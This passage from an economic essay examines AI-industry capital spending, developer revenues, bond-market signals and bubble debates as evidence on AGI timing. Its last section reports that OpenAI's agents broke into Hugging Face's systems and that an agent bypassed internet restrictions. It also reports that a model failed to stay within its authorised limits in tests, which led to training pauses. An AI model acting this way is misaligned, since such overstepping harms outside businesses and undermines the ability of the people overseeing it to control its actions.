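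Its supporters reply that they never predicted this. In their view, today's models are useful software, and AGI will need something these models lack, so sales are weak evidence of how suddenly AGI will arrive. This is a reasonable defence of one version of the view, but it doesn't help anyone who expected AI to remain a minor industry until AGI.

Developers' plans leave room for a jump. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus describes "closing the loop", in which AI improves AI, as the core of its business plan, and warns that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Cunningham and colleagues found that the evidence so far is against a self-sustaining loop. But if one appears, a company that uses two thirds of its computing for research and internal work is well placed to exploit it, and its customers might notice later than everyone else.

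### What the industry spends and earns

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in all of 2026. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity, not because it wanted less.

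| | Latest figure | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of the four firms, third quarter | over $210 billion | about $114 billion |
| OpenAI's revenue, third quarter | $10 billion | about $3.5 billion |
| Anthropic's revenue, first half | $16.3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Anthropic's computing for training, research and internal use, first half | at least $5.9 billion | at least $1.2 billion |

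Anthropic and OpenAI together earned about $27 billion in the third quarter, roughly an eighth of what the four firms invested. This ratio doesn't show whether the firms invested too much, because the data centres will last several years and also run advertising, search and other companies' software. Amazon's cloud business alone had revenue of $46 billion in the quarter, 39% more than a year earlier.

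OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues aren't fully comparable. IXBT.com's *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал, но продолжает терять по $11 млрд* (2026) explains that Anthropic counts all sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, reports that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue is now about $50 billion, whereas earlier reports put it near $70 billion, partly because of different accounting.

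Growth has also become less regular. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue was no higher at the end of November than two months earlier, and that quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. Under the loop, revenue should have risen by about a fifth over those two months.

Training will become much more expensive if current trends continue. Epoch AI projects that a computing cluster for training the most advanced models will cost over $100 billion by 2030, and that developers' revenue could match such investments if it keeps growing at recent rates.

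Anthropic may soon resemble the developer in Amodei's example. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing contracts will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, and serving customers remained as profitable as in the first half, serving them would take only about $10 billion of that computing. Anthropic would have more than $90 billion of computing left for research and would lose $35 billion a year before paying any salaries. If revenue reached the company's 2028 target of at least $190 billion, it would exceed the computing bill by at least $87 billion.

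### Who provides the money

In practice, much of the outside capital reaches developers through the large technology companies that build their data centres, rather than directly from investors as in the simple loop. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion of it, because it rents most of its computing and its suppliers pay for the buildings.

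Those suppliers can no longer cover the cost from their own income. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than they took in during the third quarter. A year earlier, they had $36.4 billion left over. Amazon accounted for most of the deficit, and Meta had its first quarterly deficit since going public in 2012. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left over.

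The companies are making up the difference in several ways:

- **Bonds.** Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).
- **Other securities.** Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities. Meta announced plans for $95 billion with support from the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom.
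- **Investment by suppliers.** Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic. They also sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes.

The last two sources make sales figures harder to interpret. If a chipmaker helps a customer raise money and the customer spends it on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker's revenue rises even if demand for AI does not. The arrangement may still be sensible, because suppliers know the industry well and share in the gains, but it concentrates the losses if demand is lower than expected.

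Shareholders have started to object. The large technology companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after their third-quarter reports, and Alphabet's shares fell 13%. Microsoft was the only one of the four with money left over, and its share price changed little. LaC News24 cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre operators could invest up to $1.16 trillion in 2027 and spend about $163 billion more than they take in.

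### What the investment implies about productivity

Companies wouldn't knowingly invest this much at a loss, so their spending should reveal what they expect from AI. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026, National Bureau of Economic Research Working Paper 35290) uses this idea to estimate how much more productive AI must become to justify the spending.

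In the model, each extra dollar a company invests earns less than the one before, and the company stops investing when the last dollar just breaks even. To break even, a dollar has to earn 40 cents a year, because the chips and buildings it buys lose 25 cents of value a year and investors want a return of 15 cents. If AI becomes twice as productive, companies reach this point with twice as much capital. The capital they want therefore grows by the same percentage as they believe productivity has grown.

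Five companies (the four above and Oracle) invested $155 billion in 2022. If that only replaced worn-out equipment, their capital stock, *K*₀, was 155/0.25, or $620 billion. Their total investment for 2024 to 2027, *I*, comes to $2,452 billion, including forecasts for the last two years. That money has to replace the first year's wear, expand the stock to its new level and then replace the greater wear on the larger stock for three years. With *δ* for the yearly loss of 25%, this gives:

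productivity factor = (*I*/*K*₀ + 1 − *δ*)/(1 + 3*δ*) = (3.95 + 0.75)/1.75 ≈ 2.7

The 15% return does not affect the estimate because it is the same before and after the rise in productivity. The estimate depends on the $1,090 billion of investment in 2027, which Wachter and Wachter projected themselves because no company had published formal guidance. If investment in 2027 matched their $755 billion for 2026, the factor would be 2.4.

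Overinvestment would matter more. Wachter and Wachter accept that managers may be too optimistic, as they were when they laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Rivals may also each build for customers that only one of them can win. Under their formula, the justified factor falls quickly as the share of unjustified investment rises:

| Share of the investment that companies should not have made | Justified productivity factor |
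|---|---|
| None | 2.7 |
| 25% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 1.6 |
| 75% | 1.0 |

One check on the effect of rivalry applies the formula to each company as if it expected to be the only survivor, which gives factors from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. This shows that every company expects a large gain from its own investment, but the gain might come from taking customers from the other four, which would not raise total productivity.

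The estimate could also be too low. Cautious managers, or companies that hold back supply to keep prices high, would invest less than the productivity gain justifies. Companies also base their investment on the revenue they expect, so the factor leaves out any benefit to customers beyond the price they pay.

Even a factor of 2.7 is far from AGI. AI made up about 3% of the economy before the boom, so the gain adds 5.4% to output by 2030, or 0.8% a year. To get larger effects, Wachter and Wachter add a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030:

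| Further jumps | Probability | Added to output by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% |
| One | 50% | 20% |
| Two | 25% | 58% |

They chose the 50% to represent maximum uncertainty, so the second and third rows cannot be inferred from companies' spending. For comparison, they interpret Amodei's "country of geniuses" as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year. Reaching the resulting $52 trillion a year would take about three more jumps. The investment planned up to 2027 can therefore pay off without AGI, so its size is not evidence that the market is paying for AGI.

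In the model, even a future collapse in orders would not necessarily mean that earlier spending was wasted. If there are no further jumps, yearly investment eventually settles at $441 billion, well under half of the 2027 figure, because companies have built what they need and only have to replace it.

### What bond prices suggest

Bond investors also bet on the future, and most of them have no stake in AI. Under the Ramsey rule, lenders who expect explosive growth should demand high interest rates. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish point out that a fear of extinction would have the same effect, because people save less for a future they don't expect to see. They find that countries with higher expected growth have higher real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates over medium terms. Greater uncertainty about the future lowers rates, because people save more as a precaution.

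Rates give little sign that investors are confident of either outcome. Wachter and Wachter put the yield on 30-year inflation-protected US bonds at 2.7% in May 2026. Suppose there is a probability *p* that explosive growth or extinction comes well before such a bond matures, and that its payment would then be worth almost nothing to its owner. The bond's price falls by the fraction *p*, which raises its yearly yield by −ln(1 − *p*)/30:

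| Probability | Rise in the yearly yield |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 7.7 points |

A yield of 2.7% is hard to reconcile with a 90% probability of AGI, but the effect of a 10% probability could easily be hidden among the other things that move bond yields. People who cite low interest rates as evidence against AGI can therefore rule out that investors are confident it is coming, but not that they take the possibility seriously.

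In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) study changes in yields instead of their level. They use 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term US yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner. The results held when they left out up to three releases or controlled for other economic news.

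This is the opposite of what the simple theory predicts for good news about AI. Taken literally, the result implies that an average model release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by about 0.1 points. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) concluded from an earlier version of the paper that markets do not. Andrews and Farboodi now conclude nearly the opposite, that investors do take transformative AI seriously, because model releases move the prices of assets that have nothing to do with AI.

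Other explanations for falling yields don't require investors to expect lower growth. Kung and Paron make this case in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. AI may move income to wealthy people who save most of it and buy bonds. In work that Andrews and Farboodi cite, Kung and Paron explain that AI could also improve the government's finances and so make its debt safer. Wachter and Wachter calculate that two extra percentage points of growth a year would cut America's debt from about 120% of output to 65% over 30 years. They estimate that this could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of the rise in interest rates.

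*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) extended the test and found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones. This fits the explanation about wealthy savers, since open models leave more of the gains with users, but doesn't prove that explanation.

The bond data are therefore better evidence that investors notice AI than of what they expect from it. Also, if all 30 falls had lasted, some yields would have dropped by about three percentage points in three years, which didn't happen. Either the effect fades or other news offset it.

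### The dispute over a bubble

If share prices are too high, developers can raise money cheaply, and AGI may come sooner than its prospects justify. The funding lasts only until prices fall. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, define a bubble as the part of a price that expected future profits can't justify. A buyer may still pay it, hoping to resell at a higher price. Measuring a bubble requires an estimate of future profits, which people disagree about.

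Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the industry. They are most worried about private AI developers with very high valuations, companies that make thin profits by building on other firms' models, and speculative data-centre projects. They think the largest public suppliers are safer because they already have high revenue and profits. Their main example is Nvidia, whose data-centre revenue reached $75.2 billion in one quarter.

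Nvidia's sales are weaker evidence against a general bubble than they seem, because they come from other companies' investment. If those companies are building too much, Nvidia's revenue is part of the bubble. Spending by the people and businesses that use AI is better evidence, and it makes a fairly good case against a general bubble. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in a year, and the company now sells its services for far more than they cost to provide.

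That doesn't make Anthropic's share price reasonable. At about $2 trillion, Anthropic is valued at roughly 29 times its yearly revenue, and OpenAI, at $1.25 trillion, at about 25 times its own. Even if Anthropic eventually kept 30% of its revenue as profit, it would need more than $330 billion in yearly revenue to bring that valuation down to 20 times profit. Investors who pay that price expect several more years of rapid growth.

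We can't settle the question from past booms either. Research that Wang and Chen cite found that a sharp rise in an industry's share prices makes a crash more likely but doesn't necessarily lower the average return, because some booms continue long enough to make up for the ones that crash.

A crash would delay AGI mainly by cutting off outside capital. In the simple loop, computing would grow 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold, if customers kept buying. The data centres would remain, but in Wachter and Wachter's model they lose a quarter of their value each year, so they would lose much of their value in a long slump.

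### The pauses of 2026

The most unusual interruptions of 2026 had causes other than demand and finance. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026). It kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

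OpenAI went further in September, after more incidents. It paused all other training of its most capable models and all other use of them with outside tools, the Press Trust of India reported (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). Reuters then reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

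If demand alone set the pace, developers would slow down when customers stopped buying or investors stopped lending. OpenAI first paused in a quarter when its revenue grew by nearly 50% and investors were still willing to cover its losses.

The short pauses probably had little effect on the arrival date. Under Gan's formula, with inputs growing at *κ* = 1 and a returns exponent of 0.5, stopping all research for two weeks delays a milestone one year away by about nine days. It delays a milestone ten years away by about two hours, because computing power keeps growing in the meantime. OpenAI stopped only part of its work in August. The pause in September had no fixed end, so it could cause a much longer delay.

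Each decision to shelve a finished model costs more. In another of Amodei's examples, a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to run, and brings in $4 billion in revenue. If the developer never releases it, a $2 billion profit becomes a $1 billion loss, leaving $3 billion less for a successor that costs $10 billion to train.

OpenAI still released a new model in October, GPT-6.1 Terra, which is meant for routine work and is half the price of two others in its range, according to PYMNTS. The missing Astra release may help explain why revenue then stopped growing, but so may the company's price cuts, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) calls aggressive.

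Withholding models can also make the path more abrupt. If a developer keeps a powerful model from customers but uses it for its own research, capability advances before revenue does, and outsiders get less warning. OpenAI reduced this risk in September by also restricting its own use of its most capable models.

The pauses partly served commercial interests, since a company whose agents attack other businesses can expect lawsuits and lost customers. A developer that cared only about profit would fix such problems, but it would have much less reason to wait for safety research that mainly protects people who aren't its customers. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as promising to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but to slow development only if the rest of the industry does too.
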